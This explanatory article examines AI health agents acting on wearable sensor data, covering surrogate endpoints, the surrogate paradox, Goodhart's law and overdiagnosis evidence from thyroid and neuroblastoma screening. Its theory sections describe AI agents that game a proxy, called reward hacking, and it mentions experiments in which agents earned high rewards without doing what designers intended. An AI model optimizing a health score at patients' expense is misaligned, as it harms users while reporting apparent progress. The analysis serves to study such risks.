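# AI health agents acting on wearable sensor data: the risks of optimizing a proxy for health

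## What AI health agents do with sensor data

An AI health agent is an AI system that reads a person's health data and chooses actions, from giving advice to changing treatment. Much of the data comes from biosensors, devices that measure the body continuously or often. Examples include smartwatches, sensor rings, chest patches and continuous glucose monitors (CGMs). A CGM is worn on the skin and estimates blood sugar every few minutes.

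The Quantified Self movement began around 2007 in the hope that phones and wearables would bring self-knowledge. According to Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026), it largely fizzled because its members had plenty of data but little insight. Large language models have revived the idea. They can explain sensor readings in ordinary words and suggest what to do next.

An AI health agent using wearable data works with proxies for health, which are measurable quantities that stand in for patient outcomes. Patient outcomes are the results that matter to a person, such as length of life, symptoms, function and avoided illness, but they arrive slowly and a watch records few of them. Resting heart rate, for example, is a proxy for fitness, since fitter people tend to have slower hearts. Medicine relies on proxies too. Researchers testing a blood pressure drug may measure blood pressure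 instead of counting strokes, because counting strokes takes years and thousands of patients. Blood pressure is then a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that takes the place of a patient outcome in a trial.

Findings can mislead in two ways. A false positive is an alert or test result that reports a condition the person does not have. *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026) describes a Google watch feature that can call emergency services when the wearer's blood oxygen collapses, and warns that a wrist tattoo can make false alarms more likely. Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person. Suppose a watch detects a few minutes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often comes and goes unnoticed, in a man who would never have had a stroke. The finding is correct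 but does not help him, and he may now take a blood thinner and bleed as a result. A better sensor reduces false positives but not overdiagnosis, which it may well increase by detecting more harmless cases.

Health agents that try to improve numbers from wearable sensors could repeat three failures already seen in medicine: overdiagnosis, harm from screening, and treatments that improve a measurement without helping the patient.

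### The loop from sensor to action

Every health agent runs some version of the same loop, which starts with a raw signal. The optical sensor in a watch shines green light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs green light, so the returning light dips with each heartbeat. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, an accelerometer records movement, and a CGM samples the fluid between cells. Apple (2026) announced in September that its newest watches measure heart rate every five seconds all day, or 17,280 times a day.

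Software then computes derived metrics. Resting heart rate is simple to compute. Heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between heartbeats, takes more processing, and Apple treats it as a key indicator of stress and recovery. Estimates of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use in hard exercise, are less direct, because a watch has to infer what a laboratory measures with a mask and a treadmill. Google's watches make even less direct estimates. They estimate monthly trends in blood pressure from pulse and motion, without a cuff, and trends in insulin resistance (how poorly the body responds to insulin) without a blood sample. According to Thng, Google pretrained the model behind the insulin feature on more than a trillion minutes of data from five million users, or roughly 139 days of wear per person.

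The agent then uses the metric to infer something about the person, usually by comparing today's value with a personal baseline. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes one such rule. The software takes the last 28 valid days, needs at least 14, and counts a reading as usual if it falls in the middle half of those days. It grades readings outside that range as slightly, moderately or far above or below usual. Because the range covers only the middle half, about half of a healthy person's days will fall outside it, so much depends on how the agent interprets "slightly". A deviation can also have many causes. A raised heart rate may come from coffee, climbing stairs, an infection or a difficult meeting. One engineer in the Timmerman Report article combined his heart rate data with his calendar and asked the AI model Claude which colleague was causing him stress,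 and Claude named one.

The agent then decides what to recommend. Apple's readiness feature, for example, reduces recent activity, vital signs and a sleep score to one number from 0 to 10 and attaches one of four recommendations: Recover, Pace Yourself, Ready, or Go For It.

The user acts on the recommendation, and the sensor records the result. Someone who rests on a Recover day changes that night's heart rate, which goes into the next score. The agent's advice then affects the data it reads. Lee and Calvo (2026), in *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, describe a harmful version of this, in which an alert about high stress frightens the wearer, the fright raises the heart rate, and the next reading seems to confirm the alert. They expect unprompted alerts to cause more trouble than answers a user has asked for, since an alert may come at a bad moment. Their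 argument is based on how such agents are designed, and they did not test it on users.

### Where errors and company choices enter

Heart rate has a true value, so Apple could check its watch's readings, which it did in a study of more than 1,000 people. A sleep score can't be checked this way because the company's staff choose its ingredients, their weights and the range that counts as good. For readiness, Apple names the data and the experts behind the algorithm but reports no test of whether people who follow the recommendations fare better. Two companies' scores also may not agree, so Kodathala and colleagues keep vendors' readiness, recovery and strain scores separate in their software.

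More mundane errors enter the record before any AI model sees it. A phone and a watch both count the same steps, a flight across time zones splits a night in two, or a new device shifts the baseline. Kodathala and colleagues never fill gaps in the data, while Google advertises that its sensor model can fill in what the device missed. Both choices are defensible, but a user can't tell from a smooth trend line which one was made.

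The model that answers questions adds further errors. Language models handle long series of numbers poorly and may answer the same question differently on different days. Kodathala and colleagues tested nine models on 100 questions about invented people, using questions with known answers. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher when tested code did the calculations than when the model read the raw export, but the gap shrank to about 7 points after they excluded runs that hit the output limit and one question that favoured their own system. On the answerable questions in an independent set, their software did slightly worse than the raw export (50% against 56%). Having code do the arithmetic helps, but the system still has to work out what the user is asking. A model can also invent things about the data, a fault that TechRadar's *Google Health's mistakes are a grave warning* attributes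 to Google's app.

Lee and Calvo add that people tend to discount text as opinion but take sensor data as fact. A sentence like "you are stressed" therefore seems more authoritative when it is based on sensor data, even if the agent only guessed at stress from heart rate. They call this the "illusion of objectivity".

A proxy can become a target at this point without anyone planning it. For *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,370 questions that people had asked Google's search engine, chatbot and fitness-tracker services. One was "To improve my sleep score, what time should I go to bed?" The person presumably wants to feel rested but asks about the score. The team's research prototype, which has sub-agents for data analysis, medical knowledge and coaching, readily answers in such terms. In a sample conversation, a user asks about their biggest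 sleep problem. The agent cites a deep-sleep share of 12.7%, against a recommended 20–25%, and an average readiness score of 48.9, against an ideal of 70–100. It asks whether the user wakes up feeling rested only after giving these figures.

### Four levels of action

How much an error matters depends partly on what the agent may do with its conclusion.

| Level | What the agent does | Who still has to act |
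|---|---|---|
| Report | Shows a metric or a trend | The user, who must interpret it |
| Advise | Recommends a behaviour, a plan or a doctor's visit | The user, who can ignore it |
| Order tests or visits | Requests a blood test, books an appointment, calls for help | A laboratory, clinic or emergency crew |
| Change treatment | Starts, stops or adjusts a drug or device | Nobody, unless the designers require approval |

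Consumer products in late 2026 mostly report and advise. Google's reports on blood pressure and insulin trends reached Pixel Watch users in September (Weaver, *Our new health and safety tools are live*, 2026). The November version of the Google Health app improved its glucose and blood pressure displays (McNeal, *Google Health app 5.12 update revamps glucose, blood pressure, and resilience tracking*, 2026). The same app gives advice through Google Health Coach, which is built on the company's Gemini models. Google describes it as a subscription service that writes weekly workout plans, suggests meals, and sends messages in the morning, after exercise and in the evening. It can use medical records, location and local weather as well as sensor data.

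Apple also uses its readiness score to advise users. The score is part of a redesign that includes a new Health app, which beta testers have had since mid-September, as Christoffel reported in *iOS 27.2 introduces Apple Health app overhaul, here's what's new* (2026). The app calculates a Health Age, which compares a user's metrics with their actual age, and lets the user buy a panel of more than 50 blood markers for $119 at about 2,000 laboratory sites in the United States. It can use some of the results to calculate the Health Age. The user still has to order the tests, so this is just short of an agent ordering them.

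OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It connects to medical records and Apple's health data, and helps people understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI did not design it to diagnose or treat, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*. The company has since extended it to Mac, Android and other platforms, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026). Oura Advisor, for the Oura ring, and WHOOP Coach, for the WHOOP band, are similar but narrower tools. EMARKETER's *Google injects Gemini AI coach into revamped health app* lists workout recommendations, sleep guidance and analysis of meal photographs among the services the two companies offer.

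Google's breathing-emergency feature calls for help by itself if the wearer does not respond. It is available only in certain European countries and only to people who opt in. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes computer-use agents for clinics, introduced in November, that operate other healthcare software. Such an agent has most of what it would need to book a visit or request a test, if the clinic allowed it.

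Automated treatment changes are already routine in diabetes care, where insulin pumps read a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) and adjust the dose through the day, mostly with fixed control rules and no language model. Agents that would manage heart failure, including the drug treatment, are in development under ADVOCATE, a US government research program.

The risk of overdiagnosis doesn't follow the order of the table. An insulin pump acts on someone with a known disease, while a monthly blood pressure trend reaches people with no diagnosis, some of whom will go on to downstream care, the visits, tests and treatments that follow an alert. Google states that its trends are not a prescreener for hypertension or diabetes and that nobody should use them to adjust medication. But Thng also suggests that users who see a persistent rise check it with a home monitor or consult a professional, which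 for the patient works much like screening.

### What changes when an agent pursues the number

Doctors also try to improve proxy measures, sometimes to follow a guideline or meet the terms of a payment scheme. An agent differs from them in how aggressively and for how long it can optimize a proxy.

A doctor might take a patient's blood pressure twice a year. An agent that receives thousands of readings a day has far more chances to find something odd, and most odd readings mean nothing. A company that lowers the agent's alert threshold can also change the care of millions of people in a single update, while a doctor who over-tests affects the patients of one practice.

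Feedback is also fast, but only for the proxy. Apple's readiness score updates during the day, while a stroke prevented by good care never appears in anyone's data. An agent that learns from feedback will therefore learn mostly about the score. *The Pitfalls of AI Health Coaches* (Nautilus, around 2024) describes a hypothetical tired user who shortens a daily fast on an AI coach's advice. The advice works by every measure the coach has, but the user feels better and so drops a plan to see a doctor, who would have found an underactive thyroid.

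AI health agents also have no natural stopping point. A medical appointment ends, and a doctor whose patient reaches the target blood pressure usually leaves the dose alone. But a readiness score of 7 could be an 8, a Health Age could always be a year lower, and the subscription renews whether or not they improve. A company could build in a stopping point, but Nautilus points out that companies have a financial stake in keeping people engaged.

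It is less clear how far today's products optimize anything. An agent's objective is the quantity that it is trained or instructed to improve, or that the company behind it is paid to improve. Neither Apple nor Google describes training its health software to raise users' scores. For now, an objective is more likely to come from instructions, since a user can set one by asking for a better sleep score.

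### The case for health agents

People often can't feel an illness developing. Thng writes in a company's product announcement that six in ten people don't realize when their blood pressure has risen. Whatever the exact figure, it is widely accepted that high blood pressure has few symptoms and that treating it prevents strokes. John Jakicic, an exercise physiologist, told Nautilus that behaviour often goes wrong before any clinical measure does. An agent can also compare a person's readings with their own past readings. A resting heart rate of 75 is unremarkable in a clinic but might be worth asking about in someone whose rate has been 58 for a year.

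The agents are also cheap and available at night, when clinics are closed. This matters most to people who have no specialist nearby. Patients with heart failure need repeated small dose changes, each checked against blood pressure, kidney function and symptoms, and someone who lives hours from the nearest cardiologist may wait months between them. Without an agent, that patient often stays on the same dose until the next visit, so even an agent that follows an imperfect proxy could do better.

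## Theory: why a measure that predicts health can fail as a target

Grey hair predicts death, but dyeing it does not lengthen life. Any proxy for health can fail in the same way. Biostatisticians and AI researchers have studied this problem, mostly separately. Biostatisticians ask when a drug trial may use a measurement in place of a patient outcome. AI researchers ask what happens when a system strongly optimizes a score that only approximates what its designers want. Both questions apply to health agents, which can choose treatments by their effect on a measurement and keep searching for choices that improve it further.

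### When a measurement can replace an outcome

Surrogate endpoints make trials smaller, shorter and cheaper, according to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. In the 1980s, researchers often justified a surrogate by its correlation with the outcome. The biostatistician Ross Prentice thought this was too weak, because the purpose of a trial is to test whether treatments differ in their effect on the outcome. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), he defined a measurement as a surrogate only if a test for a difference in the measurement between treatments is also a valid test for a difference in the outcome.

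Prentice turned the definition into two criteria that researchers can check against data. First, people with different readings must have different risks of the outcome. Second, once the readings are known, the treatment must make no further difference to risk, so its whole effect has to pass through the measurement. For example, two people with the same history of blood pressure readings must be equally likely to have a stroke, whether or not they took the drug.

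A measurement can therefore be a good surrogate for one treatment and a bad one for another. Prentice gave the example of blood pressure, which might work as a surrogate when comparing blood pressure drugs but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs, which protect the heart by a different route. This is a problem for a health agent, because its choices may range from an earlier bedtime to a new prescription. Evidence that a readiness score captures the benefits of exercise would not help establish whether it captures the effects of a sleeping pill.

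The criteria are also hard to meet. Prentice worked through a proposal to judge breast cancer screening by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis died at the same rate whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes the standard as "probably unrealistic", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people planning trials, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Checking them takes outcome data from both treated and untreated people, which researchers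 hoped a surrogate would save them from collecting.

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials: are we being misled?* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) presented this problem to medical readers. A disease can harm a patient through several pathways while the measurement follows only one of them, and a drug can have effects unrelated to the disease. Relying on the measurement can also make a good treatment look bad. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, a later article by the same two researchers and Bruce Psaty, discusses checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Trials often judge these drugs by how long patients live without their cancer growing, which appears to miss some of the drugs' longer-term effect on survival.

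### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can be misleading about the direction of a treatment's effect as well as its size. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that a treatment can harm patients even when it improves a measurement and improving that measurement is good for them. They called this the surrogate paradox and found that it could occur even with surrogates that met several of the formal definitions then in use.

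Suppose 500 of 1,000 people have an abnormal reading on their watches. Their risk of dying within a year is 5%, compared with 2% for the other 500, so 25 people in the first group and 10 in the second would die without treatment. A health agent then puts all 1,000 on a treatment that normalizes 80% of the abnormal readings, leaving 100 people with an abnormal reading and 900 with a normal one. If people whose readings become normal also have a 2% risk, 5 of the 100 and 18 of the 900 will die. That is 23 deaths instead of 35, so the dashboard would show an estimated 12 lives saved.

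But suppose the treatment also adds 2 percentage points to everyone's risk of death, perhaps by causing bleeding. This causes 20 more deaths, bringing the total to 43. The share of people with abnormal readings still falls from 50% to 10%, but eight more people die than if the agent had done nothing.

Whether the treatment does more good than harm depends on the size of its side effect and on whom the agent treats. The treatment prevents 12 deaths per 1,000 people by correcting abnormal readings, so it reduces deaths overall as long as the side effect adds less than 1.2 percentage points to the risk of death. People with normal readings gain nothing from the treatment but face the same risk from the side effect as everyone else. If the agent treated only the 500 people with abnormal readings, the side effect would kill 10 people instead of 20, and total deaths would be 33, slightly fewer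 than with no treatment.

A company could not detect the harm from the agent's own records. Among treated people, 7% of those with an abnormal reading die, compared with 4% of those with a normal one, so the reading still predicts death. To detect the harm, the company would have to compare treated and untreated people with the same reading, as Prentice's second criterion requires. Among people with a normal reading, 4% of the treated die, compared with 2% of the untreated.

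In 2013, Tyler VanderWeele traced the paradox to three causes. One is a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, like the bleeding in the example.

Another is confounding, where something else affects both the measurement and the outcome. Sick people walk less and die sooner, so a low step count predicts death more strongly than the walking itself can explain. If the abnormal reading in the example were only a sign of an underlying illness, normalizing it would leave the number of deaths at 35, and a side effect that added just half a percentage point to the risk of death would raise it to 40.

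The remaining cause is that effects differ between people. Suppose a treatment normalizes the reading of 300 people for whom an abnormal reading is harmless, but makes the reading abnormal in 100 others, for whom an abnormal reading adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death. Then 200 fewer people have an abnormal reading, and 10 more die. This happens without any side effect or hidden illness, because the people whose readings improve are not the people whose risk changes.

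A treatment can harm some of the people who take it even if it worsens nobody's readings. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a case in which the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate (the measure standing in for the health outcome), and improving the surrogate worsens nobody's outcome. Some patients still do worse because the treatment also affects the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. Many wearables compare users with their own past readings, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the readings of the people harmed may look excellent.

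Statisticians have since looked for conditions that exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three, which come from work by Parast and colleagues:

- Better readings go with better outcomes, both with the treatment and without it.
- The treatment shifts readings towards the better end across their whole range.
- Among people with the same reading, those who had the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

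The treatment that raised deaths from 35 to 43 meets every condition except the last. A wearable company could check the shift in readings from its sensor data and use old medical records to see whether untreated people with better readings live longer. To check the last condition, it would have to follow treated people until enough had died or fallen ill. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews several newer methods that require less certainty, including limits on the share of people who could be harmed despite good readings, and tests of how far the assumptions can be violated before the paradox appears.

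### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In this statistical work, researchers start with a treatment and ask whether its effect on a measurement is good evidence of its effect on patients. An agent that optimizes a measurement instead chooses the treatment for its effect on the measurement. It will tend to choose treatments that improve the measurement unusually well, including ones that improve nothing else.

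AI researchers call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also favors cases where the noise happened to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure.

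The extremal variant occurs when optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. A lower resting heart rate usually means a fitter person, but a rate of 35 beats a minute in someone who does no sport may mean that the heart's electrical system is failing. Designers who fitted their model to data from ordinary users would have seen few such cases.

In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy without advancing the goal. Beta blockers slow the heart, so an agent that could prescribe them would lower a user's resting heart rate within days without making the user fitter. Confounding, described in the literature on surrogate endpoints, leads to the same error. An agent that mistakes a sign of illness for its cause can remove the sign without treating the illness.

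In the adversarial variant, an insurer or doctor relies on a number that someone else has an interest in raising. A user whose insurer gives a discount for steps could strap the watch to a dog. A company that wants its customers to see progress could adjust its scoring formula until more of their scores improve.

One treatment can involve several of these failures. An agent might pick a drug partly because of a lucky run of readings, raise the dose beyond the range researchers have studied, and cause a direct harm that no sensor detects.

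### A formal definition of reward hacking

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its stated objective while doing badly on the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies (rules for what to do in each situation) such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true objective ranks the other higher. The abnormal reading in the worked example is hackable by this definition, because treating everyone leads to fewer abnormal readings than treating nobody (10% against 50%) but more deaths (43 against 35).

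Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but safe, because switching to a plan with a higher score never leaves the owner worse off. If only the attic earns a point, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, while the owner would rather have the other two cleaned. In this simple setting, a proxy can safely leave things out as long as everything it omits matters no more in total than any single thing it includes.

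A readiness score built from sleep, heart rate and activity leaves out pain, side effects, money and most diseases. Together, these probably matter at least as much as last night's sleep.

Skalse and colleagues then considered an agent that is free to choose any policy, including policies that mix actions at random in any proportion. They proved that some change of policy will raise the proxy and lower the true objective, unless the proxy ranks all policies just as the true objective does or gives them all the same score. When the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always at least one useful pair of proxy and objective that never conflict. This doesn't make any particular proxy safe, but it means the range of policies the agent may choose from matters as much as the choice of metric.

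The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no real agent would ever find that pair. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more practical test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation, under which the proxy and the true objective are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true objective than the reference policy.

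In medicine the natural reference is usual care. If usual care in the worked example means no treatment, a side effect of 1 percentage point gives 33 deaths. That is 10 more than the dashboard predicts but two fewer than without the agent, so it would not count as reward hacking, whereas a side effect of 2 points would. Comparing with usual care is useful because almost every agent will do worse than its own metrics predict, and patients need to know whether it does worse than the care they would otherwise have had.

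### What happens when an agent searches harder

How far an agent falls short depends on how many options it compares. Suppose it has 100 possible plans for a user, with different bedtimes, workouts or doses, and picks the one that scores highest on some metric. The metric equals the plan's true effect on health plus an independent error. The effect and the error are normally distributed with equal variance. All values are in standard deviations of the true effect, with the average plan at 0.

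The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Because the metric combines two equal sources of variation, health and error, its standard deviation is the square root of 2, or about 1.4, and the winning plan scores about 3.5. On average, health and error each account for half of that score, so the plan's true effect on health is about 1.8, while the dashboard shows 3.5.

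An agent that could measure health directly would have reached 2.5, so the noisy metric still delivers about 70% of the possible gain. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern "benign" in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. The metric becomes less informative among the top options, but health keeps improving as the agent searches.

The result changes if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Heart rate variability is prone to such errors because one missed beat makes the gap between two beats look about twice as long. Suppose that one plan in 50, chosen at random, also gets a measurement glitch. The glitches vary widely in size and are much larger than everything else in the metric.

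| Plans compared | Winner's score without glitches | Winner's health without glitches | Winner's health with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With 100 plans, there is an 87% chance that at least one has a glitch, and the agent then picks the plan with the largest glitch. Because glitches occur at random, that plan is no better for health than the average one. With 1,000 plans, a glitch almost certainly determines which plan the agent picks. The agent that compares only 10 plans does best because usually none of them has a glitch.

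A very high score can come from fairly good health combined with a fairly large upward error, or from one enormous error. When errors follow a bell curve, enormous errors are so rare that most top scores arise the first way. The second way is more likely when errors have heavy tails, and a very high score then carries almost no information about health.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved versions of this result for several distributions. When the error has a heavier tail than the goal, the metric and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top options, so pushing the metric higher does harm. They also derived a rough guide to safe selection when errors have heavy tails. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely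 would require a correlation of 0.99995. Even a correlation of 0.9 with long-term health would be remarkable for a wearable metric.

The outcome can be worse if the measure's largest errors occur in the sickest people. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a case in which large errors are more likely when the goal's value is low, and found that selecting for ever higher scores drives the goal towards its minimum. Atrial fibrillation could cause a similar problem, because software that fails to filter out the irregular beats may report high heart rate variability, which is usually a sign of good recovery. An agent looking for plans that raise variability might then favour one that provokes the arrhythmia.

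Heavy tails can also help. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results showing that optimization remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. This might apply to a health agent if a few of its options, such as sending someone with an undetected cancer to a doctor, were worth far more than the rest.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most general recent result, on fixed objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them. It identifies conditions under which an agent that perfectly maximizes such an objective ends in catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited capabilities does better still. The agent in the paper knows its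 environment and always finds the best policy, which no health agent can do. But the benefit of limiting the search also appears in the table, where the only problem is a bad sensor.

### Fast metrics and slow outcomes

An agent could correct for a bad proxy if it quickly learned how its choices affected patients. But most health outcomes take years to appear, while metrics respond within days.

Suppose the company in the first worked example ran a trial, giving the treatment to one group and withholding it from another. By the usual statistical standards, the company would need about 20 people in each group to show that the share of abnormal readings falls from 50% to 10%, and it might have the result within weeks. It would need about 9,200 people in each group and a full year to show that yearly deaths rise from 3.5% to 4.3%. By then, an agent that revised its advice every week would have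 made 52 revisions, all based on the readings.

The deaths are hard to learn from even after the year is over. A user who has a stroke in the sixth year may have followed hundreds of recommendations from a dozen versions of the software, and nobody can tell which recommendations mattered. A change in heart rate, by contrast, shows up in the data the morning after the advice that may have caused it.

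*Artificial Epidemiology* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in AI systems that write clinical records. Such a system can observe the diagnosis codes in a record and gets immediate rewards tied to them, but it can't observe the patient's actual condition, and data on clinical outcomes are late and noisy. The paper's numbers come from synthetic patients, so they don't measure the size of the effect in real hospitals.

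Testing an agent on stored data does not solve the problem either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a fixed dataset cannot contain the changes an algorithm causes once people start to follow it. Old records could show that people with lower resting heart rates live longer, but not what happens to people when an agent finds a way to lower theirs.

### How often proxies fail

This theory does not establish how often optimizing a health metric does harm, or how likely a particular agent with a particular metric is to harm its users. Chen and colleagues proved only that the surrogate paradox is possible, and Skalse and colleagues only that a bad pair of policies nearly always exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a much broader analysis of AI risk, likewise says that a correlation between a proxy and a goal does not justify maximizing the proxy, but that it doesn't follow that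 every proxy becomes harmful or that more optimization always makes things worse.

Doctors have targeted high blood pressure for decades, and lowering it prevents strokes. But drug trials have also found treatments that improved a measurement and killed patients, and AI agents in experiments have earned high rewards without doing what their designers intended.

In the first worked example, the treatment did harm because its side effect was above 1.2 percentage points. In the second, the agent lost nearly all its gains because one plan in 50 had a glitch. Predicting how a given agent will affect health requires numbers like these, and no theorem provides them. The size of a side effect has to be measured by following patients, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy-tailed errors are in real applications.

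## Population records and the arithmetic of constant testing

Several countries have tested large numbers of people who felt well, and their cancer registries and death records show what followed.

Nobody can identify overdiagnosis in a single patient, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can find out what it would have done. Epidemiologists look for it in whole populations by comparing diagnoses with deaths. If a disease is becoming more common, deaths should rise along with diagnoses. If a new test catches dangerous cases in time, deaths should fall, and so should the number of people whose disease has already spread at diagnosis. When diagnoses rise and deaths stay flat, the most likely explanation is that most of the extra cases were harmless. The case is stronger if researchers already know that many people have the disease without being diagnosed. Papillary cancer is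 the most common type of thyroid cancer, and *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* (Francis, Davies and colleagues, 2026) cites autopsies that found small, undiagnosed papillary cancers in about 10% of people.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer screening program in 1999. It did not cover the thyroid, but many hospitals and clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the neck as a paid extra at routine check-ups. Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*, reviewed the records of 5,796 patients to see how doctors had found their tumours. Between 1999 and 2008, yearly diagnoses rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people, while deaths hardly changed. Tumours under 20 mm made up 94% of the rise, and the median tumour size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm.

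According to the medical records, screening accounted for only two thirds of the increase, and doctors had found many of the other tumours because of symptoms. But by 2008 the median tumour in that group measured 9 mm. Park and colleagues consider this too small for patients to notice or doctors to feel at such high rates, so ultrasound probably found many of these tumours too.

The later fall in diagnoses is stronger evidence. In 2014 a public campaign urged Koreans not to have routine thyroid scans, and thyroid cancer operations fell by 35% within a year. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which adjusts for age differently and so reports higher rates, found that diagnoses fell from 91.9 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015. No plausible cause of cancer could have fallen by nearly half in three years.

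*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* used lung cancer and stroke for comparison. Richer Koreans had less of both, but they had more thyroid scans, more thyroid cancer diagnoses and more complications from surgery. Poorer Koreans were more likely to die of thyroid cancer. Access to ultrasound explains this pattern better than a difference in the disease would.

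The extra diagnoses led to a lot of surgery. Of the 434,228 patients in Kim and colleagues' data, 90% lost all or part of the thyroid, and 92% received thyroid hormone for more than 90 days. In *What overdiagnosis looks like*, Lumley (2014) quotes an analysis of more than 15,000 Korean patients who had the operation. The surgery damaged calcium regulation in 11% of them and paralysed a vocal cord in 2%.

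Some researchers think the disease has also become more common. Druszcz, Łapińska and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, note that large and advanced tumours have increased in some countries. They suspect that obesity and pollution contribute, but still regard overdiagnosis as the main cause. In a simulation of the United States by Francis and colleagues, even a 3% annual increase in underlying risk since 1975 explained very little of the rise in diagnoses.

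One study estimated that 72% to 94% of papillary thyroid cancers diagnosed in the United States between 1991 and 2019 were overdiagnosed. It counted as overdiagnosed every patient who would have died of something else, including people whose tumours would have caused symptoms, so the share of cancers that would never have caused harm is probably lower.

### Neuroblastoma in Japan, Quebec and Germany

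Neuroblastoma is a cancer of nerve tissue in young children. Most of these tumours release chemicals that show up in urine, so a cheap test can find them before symptoms appear. Doctors in Kyoto began testing six-month-old babies in 1973, and Japan extended the program nationwide in the mid-1980s. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, reports that survival among Kyoto's patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began.

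Researchers in Quebec and Germany compared screened and unscreened regions. Quebec offered a urine test for neuroblastoma to every baby born over five years. Woods (2021), in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*, reports that doctors there diagnosed 118 cases, against an expected 54.5. By age nine, 4.8 per 100,000 of the screened children had died of neuroblastoma, compared with 3.3 to 5.3 in the unscreened regions.

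Six German states offered neuroblastoma screening at age one, while the other ten served as controls. *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age* (Berthold, Spix and colleagues, 2021) reported 13.4 cases per 100,000 births in the screening states and 9.3 in the others. Screening did not reduce the number of cancers that had already spread widely. Death rates were 3.5 per 100,000 births in the screening states and 3.8 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

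Japan then stopped its own neuroblastoma screening program, on the advice of a government committee that met in 2003. *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma* (Ioka, Inoue and colleagues, 2016) tracked the disease in Osaka. Among babies under one, yearly diagnoses had risen from 27.7 per million in the late 1970s to 220.6 in the early 1990s. After screening ended, they fell to 27.5, and deaths did not rise.

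Woods explains that most of the neuroblastomas found by screening would have disappeared untreated or were easy to cure. The dangerous ones often grew too fast for a single test to catch, or did not release the chemicals it measured. The US National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* estimates that screening overdiagnosed up to seven babies per 100,000, and lists deaths from treatment complications among the harms. Woods cites an estimate that the United States and Canada spared 9,200 children unnecessary treatment by studying the test before adopting it.

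A government-funded group in Japan did find 72% lower neuroblastoma mortality among children who took part than among those who didn't. But only about 10% of children stayed out, and according to Katanoda they may have had a higher risk of dying from other causes too. The group planned to check this, but the health ministry refused access to the death certificates. Studies that compare smartwatch owners with non-owners have the same problem, because the owners are probably richer and fitter to begin with.

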